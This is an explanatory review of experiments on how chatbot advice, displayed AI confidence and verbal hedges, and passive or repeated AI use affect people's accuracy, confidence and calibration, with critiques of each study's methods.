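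Participants with a chatbot were more confident even though it was wrong about half the time. At the end of the first experiment, they rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without AI. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by only about five points, to 51%, so overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) grew from about 20 points to 26. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

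In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% on a single puzzle without it. Confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong. It was still somewhat useful for finding mistakes, since the odds of a correct answer were 22% higher when the rating was ten points higher.

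#### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong was 20.4% without a time limit and 12.1% with one. With the time limit, these users still solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, more than twice the 32.6% that people solved in the same time without the chatbot.

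In the third experiment, some participants received payment for right answers and immediate feedback on each answer. Payment and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also raised accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong from 30.7% to 45.5%, and accuracy without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%. Compared with working alone, a wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without payment and feedback, and by about 19 points with them. The baseline is rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but the comparison suggests that payment and feedback improved people's thinking in general and did not remove the harm from wrong advice.

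Feedback can also help show whether people defer to an AI rationally. Someone who follows an AI only because they believe it is usually right should follow it less after seeing it fail. Many participants did, but they still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. They may have needed more time to learn, because they had the chatbot for only six puzzles.

Shaw and Nave agree that surrender can be rational, since in structured tasks the best policy may be to defer to an AI that is more accurate than the user. Even in their first experiment, people with the chatbot were slightly more accurate overall than people without it. They did worse on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, and their confidence was a poor guide to which puzzles those were.

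### Law-school reasoning problems

People who use AI can also overestimate their total score. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the admission test for American law schools (*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, 2024; later version published in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*). Participants with AI had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem before answering.

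In the first study, 246 people using ChatGPT averaged 13.0 correct answers, about 3.5 more than 3,543 people in earlier research who worked without AI. The ChatGPT users estimated that they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate that the researchers round up to four points.

That study had no comparison group of its own. For the second study, the researchers recruited 500 people, split them into groups with and without AI, and promised extra money for an accurate estimate. The table gives the results for the 452 people they kept in the analysis.

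| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mean confidence in right answers | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The group with ChatGPT had higher scores and gave higher estimates of their scores, but both groups overestimated by about the same amount. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups. The title of Aalto University's account of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore misleading. People overestimated their scores with AI, but the second study doesn't show that AI was the cause.

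The first study suggested a causal effect. In a statistical model, its participants' estimated bias was about twice that of the earlier sample without AI. But the second study found no clear difference in bias, and it is a better test because both groups took part under the same conditions.

Participants also overestimated ChatGPT. After the first study, they guessed on average that it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems alone, when its actual average was 13.7. About 59% described relying heavily on it. Someone who believes ChatGPT gets almost 18 answers right, and who copies most of its answers, could reasonably estimate their own score at 16 or 17. That false belief can't explain why people without AI also overestimated their scores, so the two groups may have made similar errors for different reasons.

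#### Differences between stronger and weaker performers

Fernandes and colleagues also examined the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate their performance the most. In their model, the share of answers that a person believes they got right depends on:

Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill, b is a bias shared by the group, σ is the noise in people's knowledge of their own skill, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When σ is 1, everyone's estimate shifts in the same way. When σ is larger, estimates bunch towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate more than strong ones.

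In the second study, σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, which was not clearly different from 1. The Dunning–Kruger pattern therefore largely disappeared with AI, but this doesn't show that AI helped weak performers judge themselves accurately. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT may have brought people's scores closer together while leaving them all similarly unaware of their mistakes.

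Koch suggests that people using AI judge themselves by the quality of the finished work, which AI makes more similar from person to person. In both studies, participants who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

### How a fluent answer could create confidence

Marcoccia et al. and Shaw and Nave explain the rise in confidence in similar ways. They propose that a quick, fluent answer from an AI gives the person no reason to doubt it, so the person adopts it and takes the ease of reaching it as a sign that it is correct. The experiments tested some of these steps directly, but the others are inferences.

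Both research teams randomly assigned people to have access to AI or not, so we can be sure that access itself changed people's answers and their confidence. Neither team tested the effect of fluency, because nobody received the same advice in clumsy language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave also did not test whether the chatbot's human-like features led people to surrender.

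**Instant, fluent answers may not trigger doubt.** A hard question normally feels hard, and that feeling prompts people to check their answer or admit that they don't know. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent AI answers weaken this feeling, especially for novices. The film and puzzle experiments didn't measure it, which they could have done by asking people how hard each question felt.

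The fall in abstention is consistent with this step, but Marcoccia and colleagues give two other possible explanations. People may trust the AI, or having an answer ready may make committing to one seem to have fewer drawbacks. The researchers say their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also find it striking that confidence rose, because advice that contradicts a person's own answer normally lowers confidence. But they did not record what participants thought before seeing the advice. Many may have had no answer for the AI to contradict.

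**The person adopts the answer.** This step has the best support, because Shaw and Nave could compare each participant's answer with the chatbot's. People often gave the chatbot's wrong answer, but the results don't show how much they thought about it first. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere.

**The person reads ease as a sign of correctness.** This step is the least certain because, although all three sets of experiments measured confidence, none varied how easy an answer was to read or accept while keeping its content the same. Longer explanations raised confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, but this doesn't test the step, because a longer text isn't necessarily easier to read or accept.

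Believing that the AI is usually right would also make people more confident, even if fluency had no effect. The high estimates of ChatGPT's score in the law-school study suggest that this belief is part of the explanation. To separate the two effects, researchers could give everyone the same answers and tell them truthfully how often the AI is right, but present the answers fluently to one group and awkwardly to another. If people treat fluency as a sign of correctness, the group with fluent answers should be more confident.

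## How the confidence an AI displays changes the user's

An AI system can display its confidence as a number ("80%"), a label ("high confidence") or a phrase ("I'm not sure, but"). Designers hope users will follow the system when its confidence is high and check its answer when its confidence is low. The display can also change how confident users are in their own answers, even on questions where they haven't yet seen the AI's answer.

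### What a displayed number should do

Displayed AI confidence is evidence about the answer, so we can work out how far it should move a user. Suppose a doctor thinks a nodule is 60% likely to be harmless, and an AI then calls it harmless with 80% confidence. If harmless and suspicious nodules are equally common, both confidence levels are well calibrated, and the doctor and the AI draw on independent evidence, the odds multiply:

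(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 86%, so the doctor should be surer than either the doctor or the AI was alone. If the AI had called the nodule suspicious with 80% confidence, the odds that it is harmless would fall to 1.5 ÷ 4, a probability of 27%. The doctor should then switch to "suspicious" with 73% confidence. Adopting the AI's 80% makes sense only if that figure already reflects everything the doctor knows.

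After people see how confident an AI is in its answer, their confidence in their own next unaided answer seems to move towards the AI's. But an AI's confidence about one scan, for example, is poor evidence of how well a doctor will read the next one alone.

### Confidence alignment

In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. On every question, they gave their own answer and a confidence between 51% and 100%. When working with the AI, they then saw its prediction and confidence. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and the confidence it displayed averaged 80.4%.

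The researchers randomly assigned the AI to advise, to act as an equal partner, or to make the decision itself. They also told a randomly chosen half of the participants after each question whether the answers were right.

For each stage, Li and colleagues measured the gap between a person's average confidence and 80.4%. They call that average self-confidence, although it measures decision confidence in unaided answers. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations smaller in the middle stage than in the first. In the last stage, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in the first. The AI's role made no significant difference, so the AI seems to have affected even people who only watched it decide.

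Participants rated their confidence in each answer before they saw the AI's view of the same question, so they can't have used the AI's confidence as evidence about that answer. Li and colleagues suggest that people imitate the AI's confidence, as people working in pairs imitate each other's. Participants may also have used the AI's displayed confidence to judge how hard the questions were, or which part of the rating scale to use.

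Feedback weakened the effect. Without feedback, the gap was 0.53 standard deviations smaller in the middle stage and 0.41 smaller in the last. With feedback, it was 0.32 and 0.18 smaller, and the 0.18 reduction was not significant. Feedback probably drew people's confidence towards their own accuracy, which averaged about 64%.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI throughout or that saw an AI with a different level of confidence. In the middle stage, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI, so the gap would also have narrowed if practice had made everyone slightly surer. The researchers reply that accuracy stayed the same and that some people who began above the AI's level came down. But people can grow more comfortable with a task without getting better at it, and some people who give unusually high ratings in one stage will give lower ones in the next by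 chance. Randomly assigning some people to an AI that displays 65% confidence and others to one that displays 90% would be a better test.

Among the 90 people the AI advised, the average gap between their confidence and the AI's fell from 7.9 points for first answers to 3.0 points for final ones. Moving toward the AI's confidence may have been reasonable, because participants probably had few relevant facts that the AI lacked.

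The shift in confidence about unaided answers is harder to defend. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the same shift would have improved theirs. The AI's displayed confidence was well calibrated for its own answers but was a bad guide to how often most participants were right.

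### When the display is right or wrong

A confidence display that misrepresents how likely the AI's answers are to be right causes more obvious harm. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles.

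A label counted as calibrated if it was "high" on right advice or "low" on wrong advice, and as miscalibrated if it was the reverse. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated ones, and five had "medium" labels. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with calibrated labels and by 2 points after advice with miscalibrated ones.

The table shows two kinds of mistake, measured with scores that Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023. The automation bias score is the odds ratio defined earlier. The score for excessive caution, which the researchers call conservatism bias, has the same formula as the earlier score for self-anchoring bias. A score above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right response.

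| Score | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Excessive caution | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

Excessive caution about the AI's advice was a bigger problem than excessive trust. People resisted wrong advice more often than they followed it, even when the AI's confidence was labelled "high", but they rejected most of its corrections when its confidence was labelled "low".

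Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels didn't fit the advice. A simpler explanation is that people followed advice labelled "high" more than advice labelled "low". Wrong advice with a miscalibrated label is wrong advice labelled "high", so the automation bias score is 0.46 for both. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap between 20 points and 2. The researchers used people's confidence ratings in a combined score for reliance, which doesn't show how much the labels changed those ratings.

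*Beyond Predictions* provides a cleaner comparison because it randomly assigned people to see an AI's income predictions with or without its confidence. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the confidence figures and 79.0% without them. When the AI was wrong but its confidence figure was high, showing the figure made the odds that people followed the AI about 2.8 times as high. When the AI was wrong and the figure was suitably low, showing it cut those odds by 39%.

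Confident mistakes can also make people doubt an AI's displayed confidence after it has become reliable again. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which people judged whether an AI's answers were right and bet up to ten cents on each judgement. The questions were fictional, so participants had little to go on except the displayed confidence. One group saw ten ordinary questions, then five confident wrong answers, then 45 more questions with reasonable confidence figures.

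After question 40, that group was still less confident, betting an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen no such mistakes. But their accuracy in judging the AI's answers had nearly recovered, at 90% compared with the other group's 92%. In a related comparison, five right answers given with very low confidence did less damage than five confident mistakes.

Fregosi and colleagues discuss earlier research in which deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes made users more accurate, because people misjudge probabilities. If users give too little weight to advice with a well-calibrated confidence of 80%, displaying 90% might lead them to give it the right weight. But exaggeration would also make the AI's mistakes more persuasive, and users who discovered it might stop trusting the display.

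### Numbers and verbal hedges

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. *U-Lens* (2026), which reviews earlier work, notes that such phrases may seem more natural to users because people express doubt this way. The phrases are less precise than numbers, though numbers can be ambiguous too. According to Fregosi and colleagues, one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium.

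In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), an early test of hedges with language models, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers varied which answers had hedges, so a hedge was no sign that an answer was wrong.

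| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |

First-person hedges significantly changed the first three measures, while impersonal ones did not. Neither changed people's average confidence in their own answers, but people who saw first-person hedges were less confident when the AI hedged (4.26) than when it didn't (4.42).

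First-person hedges made people more accurate even though the hedges carried no information. People who saw them more often reported searching the internet, which helped them catch wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 52.0% with a hedge and 43.6% without one. When it was right, accuracy was 89.2% with a hedge and 92.2% without. If people reacted the same way to a better system, random hedges would lower accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. People without any AI did at least as well as those who saw hedges, answering 74.2% of the questions correctly.

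*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested numerical displays with 192 people and similar medical questions. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and half of them were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw the uncertain words highlighted in red.

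People who saw no uncertainty information from the AI rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.25 out of five on average. The average was lower for people who saw a single score (4.09) or a score for each step (3.96), but not significantly lower for those who saw highlighted words. Accuracy and confidence in the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The lower confidence did not lead to more checking. People who saw a score for each reasoning step clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display seemed to give people enough information to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often (73.0% compared with 67.4%). The displays also differed in design and in how the researchers calculated the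 scores, so the level of detail may not have caused these differences.

In one experiment, hedges lowered people's confidence in the AI, and in the other, numbers lowered people's confidence in their own answers. These results don't establish that words and numbers affect different kinds of confidence, because neither experiment compared words with numbers directly, and the two experiments' interfaces and AI answers differed in many other ways.

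### When copied confidence stops being useful

People use their own confidence to decide when to override an AI, as participants did in the visual-puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. This works well if people are most confident where they are most accurate. If their confidence shifts to match the AI's, it no longer shows which decisions they are likely to get right on their own.

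Suppose a doctor is right on 95% of scans that come with an old image for comparison and 60% of scans that don't. An AI is right on 80% of each kind and always displays 80% confidence. When the doctor and the AI disagree, the more confident answer is used, and a coin toss decides if they are equally confident.

| | With an old image | Without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence and accuracy alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
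| AI's confidence and accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Joint accuracy if the doctor's confidence stays the same | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Joint accuracy if the doctor's confidence becomes 80% | 87.5% | 70% | 78.75% |

Once the doctor has copied the AI's confidence, the two together do slightly worse than the AI would alone. But the doctor's average confidence has risen by only 2.5 points and is still close to the doctor's average accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the harm.

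Partial copying may do no harm. If the doctor's confidence moved halfway to the AI's, it would be 87.5% with an old image and 70% without one. The doctor would still be surer than the AI in the first case and less sure in the second, so joint accuracy would stay at 87.5%. Li and colleagues found that people's average confidence moved partway toward the AI's, but averages don't show whether their confidence still varied usefully from question to question.

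Their data do suggest a related problem. Among participants who received AI advice, those with worse calibration rejected good advice more often (a correlation of 0.34) and accepted bad advice less often (−0.23). They also made less accurate final decisions (−0.22). Most were overconfident, so a display that raised their confidence further could have made them less willing to accept corrections. These are correlations between people, and the experiment did not randomly assign calibration.

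*Alignment* can also refer to how an AI's confidence and people's confidence in their own predictions are related across cases. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that when the two are aligned in this sense, the best rule for combining them can be easier to learn. This result is not a reason for users to adopt the confidence the AI displays.

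### Training people's own confidence

Designers can also try to improve users' calibration before showing them any advice. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) first compared three methods with 241 people who predicted incomes without AI. One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. A second group could bet small amounts on each answer. A third group practised on 20 extra questions and learned after each one whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a chart of their calibration.

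Participants trained with any of the three methods were more accurate than those without training. Explaining why an answer might be wrong and practising with feedback also reduced calibration error, but betting did not. Explaining why an answer might be wrong was more mentally demanding. Untrained participants had the worst calibration, yet they considered their confidence more appropriate than participants in the two groups whose calibration improved considered theirs.

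The researchers then tested training that consisted of practice with feedback. The 117 participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. When trained participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than untrained participants to choose the answer of whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They also showed less underreliance, but not significantly less overreliance.

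Even the fall in underreliance is weak evidence that training improved how people used advice. The trained group had practised on 20 extra questions with answers, and got 78% right before seeing the AI's advice, more than the untrained group. People who are right more often will agree with correct advice more often, even if they ignore the advice. On a stricter measure, counting only questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, training did not significantly improve accuracy. A comparison group given the same practice and answers, but no information about their calibration, would separate the effect of practice from the effect of that information.

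Feedback may still help by keeping people's confidence in line with their own results, as the later experiment by Li and colleagues suggests, but it can't correct a misleading display. Trained participants in the study by Ma and colleagues made fewer errors than untrained participants when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more errors when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

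## Whether confidence falls with long or repeated use

The experiments on displayed confidence, like most of those on wrong advice, measured how people respond to one answer at a time. People who worry that AI makes its users doubt themselves are usually thinking of longer use. They may mean that confidence falls during one long conversation, over repeated tasks or sessions, or once people go back to working without the AI.

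None of the main studies varied conversation length, so there is almost no evidence on whether confidence falls during one long conversation. On repeated use, one experiment compared people with and without AI advice over a single session, and another study followed AI users for a month but analysed their accuracy, not their confidence. The effect of losing access to the AI is better studied. Three experiments tested people without AI after only some of them had used it, and one of the three found that earlier AI use had left people less confident.

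### One long conversation

To test whether long conversations lower confidence, researchers would have to randomly assign how long each person talks to the AI. If people choose for themselves, those who still have doubts after the first answer are more likely to keep asking questions. Long conversations would then end with less confident users even if talking to the AI had changed nobody's confidence.

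A fair test of conversation length would also have to give everyone the same information. A chatbot usually gives more facts in 12 messages than in three, and more detail tends to make people surer that an AI is right. The test could split one explanation into three messages for some people and 12 for others, then ask everyone the same confidence question.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) came closest to studying long conversations. Its 67 participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake, and discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They stated their confidence from 0 to 100% before and after each conversation. Conversations could run to nine exchanges and averaged about nine, so there were few short ones to compare with long ones.

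The researchers analysed whether judgements were correct, not how confident people were. Participants who were right at the start kept their answer in 98.7% of conversations. But the chatbot was instructed to argue for the truth, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to nine exchanges with an AI that was wrong.

### Planning events with and without advice

The best evidence on repeated use comes from the two event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues. In the first, 200 people planned a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party, in random order. They could request advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand, and everyone who asked about an event saw the same text. Before and after each plan, they rated their self-confidence and their confidence in the AI on a scale of one to seven.

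Most people wanted the advice, with 126 requesting it for all four events and 16 never requesting it. Planning an event raised self-confidence more among people who declined the advice than among those who requested it, who gained more confidence in the AI.

Participants chose whether to take the AI's advice, so the results don't show that taking it lowers self-confidence. Those who declined had been more confident from the start. They also had new evidence of their ability, because they had just produced a plan alone. Colombatto and colleagues add that people may have raised their ratings to justify turning down help.

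#### When the researchers assigned the advice

The second experiment removed that choice. The researchers randomly assigned 146 people to see advice for their second and third events, and 154 to see none. Neither group saw advice for the first or fourth event.

This time, self-confidence rose more among people who saw the advice. The researchers conclude that the advice caused the difference, and compare the result with studies in which people rated their own knowledge more highly after searching the internet. People may mistake what they have just read for something they already knew.

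The evidence for this increase is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the average rating after the task was the same in both groups. The difference was that people's later ratings followed their earlier ones less closely with advice. According to the statistical model, someone who began one standard deviation below average ended 0.79 below average without advice and 0.68 below with it. Someone who began one standard deviation above average ended slightly lower with advice than without it. The advice seems to have reassured people who doubted themselves, but it didn't raise self-confidence overall.

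Even that difference was only just significant (p = 0.042), and it is less convincing because the researchers added 100 people after the first 200 gave an inconclusive result, as they had planned to do. The effect on confidence in the AI was much clearer. People who saw the advice rated the AI 0.24 standard deviations higher after the task, allowing for their earlier ratings (p < 0.001).

The advice made plans more complete overall, but it also made people more likely to overlook steps it left out. People who saw it included 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for people who didn't. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from the advice for each event. People who saw the advice included 17.9% of those steps, compared with 24.7% for people who planned alone.

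#### The fall across the session

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether the advice had a lasting effect by comparing self-confidence before the first event with self-confidence before the fourth. It fell slightly over the session (B = −0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.011). The total fall was about 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.18 if the model counted each event as a separate step. The order of events was random, so the fall can't be due to a harder event at the end.

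Self-confidence fell by the same amount in the 146 people who saw AI advice and the 154 who did not (p = 0.997 for the difference between the groups). Without the second group, the researchers would have measured self-confidence before any contact with the AI, provided advice twice, taken it away and found a drop, which they would probably have mistakenly blamed on the AI.

Any study in which everyone uses AI has this problem. Such a study can also miss a real effect. If the AI raised self-confidence by as much as the session itself lowered it, a comparison of before and after would show no change.

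Confidence ratings also depend on when people are asked. Across the two experiments, people tended to rate themselves higher just after finishing a plan than just before starting it. Someone can therefore become more confident during each task and still start the last one less confident than they started the first.

The experiment can't rule out a carry-over effect that is small or takes longer to develop, because people saw advice for only two events. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people judged each new event from long-standing beliefs about their ability rather than from how the last plan had gone. How well someone plans a dinner party may also be weak evidence of whether they can plan a recruitment event. Carry-over would be more likely to appear in a series of similar tasks.

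### Passive and active use

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management each completed two writing tasks based on their jobs. For the first task, the researchers assigned each person to write without AI, to write a draft and then ask the AI to refine it, or to copy and paste what the AI produced. For the second task, everyone wrote without AI.

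After the first task, the researchers asked people about their self-efficacy, defined as their confidence that they can complete a task without AI. This report calls that self-confidence. Self-efficacy was nearly 10% lower among people who had copied the AI's text than among those who had written without AI. People who had collaborated with the AI did not differ meaningfully from those who had written without it.

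The gap persisted after the second task, even though everyone wrote that one without help. Because the researchers assigned the conditions, this is causal evidence that passive use can lower self-confidence and that the effect can carry over to a later task. It is the clearest such evidence among the studies of longer or repeated use.

The result is limited evidence of lasting damage, because the whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes and "persisted" means only that the effect survived one further task. Penn State's account suggests that returning to work without AI can't easily undo the loss, but the researchers would need to retest people after several tasks or weeks to know that.

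By the end of the experiment, people who copied text had written one piece themselves, while people in the group without AI had written two. Some of the gap in self-confidence may come from this difference in practice. If so, people told to copy a colleague's text might have lost confidence too. A group with those instructions would show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

The difference between passive and active use may explain why Colombatto and colleagues found no carry-over. Their participants could use as much or as little of the advice as they liked. In the experiment with assigned advice, only 25% of the plans written with it scored above 80% for similarity to the AI's text, so most people had done at least some of the work themselves.

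#### A survey of 1,923 workers

A much larger study found the same pattern but can't show what caused it. UDLAP's *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence*, which summarises a report in TIME, describes 1,923 workers in the United States and Canada who used generative AI for tasks such as planning a salary negotiation. Those who accepted its responses with little or no change tended to be less confident in their own reasoning and to feel that the ideas were less their own. Those who edited, questioned or rejected its suggestions felt more confident. Senior workers overrode the AI more often and were more confident.

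The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI passively, so the study does not establish the headline's claim that letting AI do the work erodes confidence. People who already doubt themselves may accept more of what an AI writes. Seniority could also affect both confidence and how much AI output people accept, because experienced workers may have better reasons to be confident and may find more mistakes in the AI's answers.

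There is good evidence that confidence affects how people use AI. In the first event-planning experiment, people with less self-confidence before a task copied more of the advice they requested. *Designing Against Deskilling*, a 704-person experiment on fraction arithmetic, found something similar. Participants first rated their confidence in solving such problems without AI from one to five, and each additional point was associated with 68% lower odds of later asking the AI for a complete answer. The AI can't have caused these ratings, since people gave them before using it. But the result doesn't prove that confidence itself reduced their use of AI, because people who are good at fractions are likely to be confident and to need less help.

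Experts quoted in TIME describe a loop in which people with low self-confidence defer to AI and lose more confidence by doing so. The Penn State experiment supports the idea that deferring lowers confidence, and these findings fit the idea that less confident people defer. Nobody has yet followed the same people through the whole loop.

The sample was also unusual. AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence* reports that the researchers recruited through professional networks, online forums and LinkedIn to reach people who already used AI in their daily work. Every participant used AI during the study, so the study can't show whether AI made even the passive users less confident.

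### Handing over memory and judgement

How an AI affects confidence may also depend on which mental work people hand over to it. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made diagnostic decisions with different levels of support for memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked without support. Those who handed over judgement alone became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

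This shows that the kind of support can affect calibration, and even reverse the direction of the error. But people can become underconfident without losing confidence, if their accuracy rises faster than their confidence does. That may be what happened with full support.

A sense of ownership could still explain the reversal. A person who remembers the facts and lets the AI weigh them may feel that the conclusion is partly their own, and that feeling may disappear if the AI also stores the facts. A difference in how much each kind of support improved accuracy would also explain the reversal.

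### Time pressure

Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, studied people who gave advice to an AI instead of receiving it. Thirty computing students first played the video game Pac-Man alone for five minutes. An AI agent then took over and asked them from time to time which way it should go. In one five-minute round they could take as long as they liked to answer, and in another the agent ignored any advice that took longer than five seconds. Half the students had the round with the five-second limit first.

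At the end, eight of the 15 students who had faced the time limit first agreed that their self-confidence had decreased under time pressure. None of the students who had started without a limit agreed, and 12 disagreed. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Shajari and colleagues conclude that people need time to get used to an AI before it puts them under time pressure.

The comparison is evidence about the effect of the order of the rounds only if the two groups were similar to begin with, which is far from certain with 15 people in each. It is not evidence that working with an AI lowers self-confidence, because nobody played under time pressure without the AI. The same students might have felt just as bad about a countdown in a game without it.

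Each student also answered the confidence question only once, after both rounds, so the study measured how students remembered their confidence changing rather than how much it changed. Memory may have affected the two groups differently. Students who faced the time limit first had just finished an easier round when they answered, and the contrast may have made the timed round seem worse.

The share of students who said they trusted the AI rose from 20% to 70%, but the earlier question was about AI agents in general and the later one was about the agent in the game. Someone can distrust AI agents in general and still trust one to play Pac-Man, so the increase may not reflect a change of mind. The title nonetheless suggests that trust in the AI rose while self-confidence fell.

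Shajari and colleagues also describe earlier research by Park and colleagues, in which writing with a language model lowered people's self-efficacy and raised their trust in AI. This agrees with the result for passive writing. But the session itself could also cause a fall during writing, as it did in the event-planning experiment.

### When the AI is gone

People who rely on an AI and then lose access to it may become less accurate and less confident. If their accuracy falls but their confidence doesn't, they may become overconfident.

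#### A month of judging news

Rani and colleagues tested their 67 participants at the start, after two weeks and after four. At each session, participants judged four news items alone, discussed the same items with the chatbot, and then judged new ones without it. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. But participants' accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

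The researchers describe this as a sign that people may come to depend on AI and lose the ability to spot fakes. A lasting loss of skill should also appear at the start of each session, before people talk to the chatbot. Accuracy at that point fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.127). People seem to have recovered most of their ability between sessions, which suggests tiredness or a short-lived habit of relying on the chatbot. Rani and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

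Nearly all of the decline came from fake items. People might have learned to leave the checking to the chatbot, or they might have been tired. A tired person who stops looking for flaws will accept more fakes without getting any worse at recognising real news.

The study had no group that judged news for a month without AI, a weakness the second event-planning experiment avoided. People may have become bored, or the later items may have been harder. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and ten failed attention checks, so those who remained may not be typical.

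The study provides only indirect evidence about confidence. The researchers used participants' written comments to class 18 of the 67 as sceptics who came to trust the AI. Some of these 18 said it had taught them to recognise false information, so they may have become surer of their own ability while the group's accuracy fell. However, the categories are not very reliable, because the researchers describe five distinct types of participant but use the same person's comments to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

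The rate at which participants expressed agreement with the chatbot also rose, from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last. The chatbot had classified every item correctly in earlier tests, so participants had good reason to agree with it, and the rise need not mean that they had less confidence in themselves.

#### Practising fractions

The fraction experiment is a better test because it had a comparison group and measured confidence as well as accuracy. In August 2026, it had 704 people practise on ten problems and then take a six-question test without AI. Some practised alone, while the others had an assistant that gave hints by default and a complete answer only on request.

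One group with the assistant also received feedback after each problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice, and pointed out something to notice about their understanding. Another group earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for. Another had both the feedback and the points system.

After practising, everyone predicted how many of the six test questions they would get right. During the test, they rated their confidence in each answer. The predicted scores in the table are each group's average score minus its average underestimate.

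| Practice | Average score out of 6 | Average predicted score | Area under the type 2 ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| With AI | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.70 |
| With AI and feedback | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.75 |
| With AI and fewer points for more help | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.76 |
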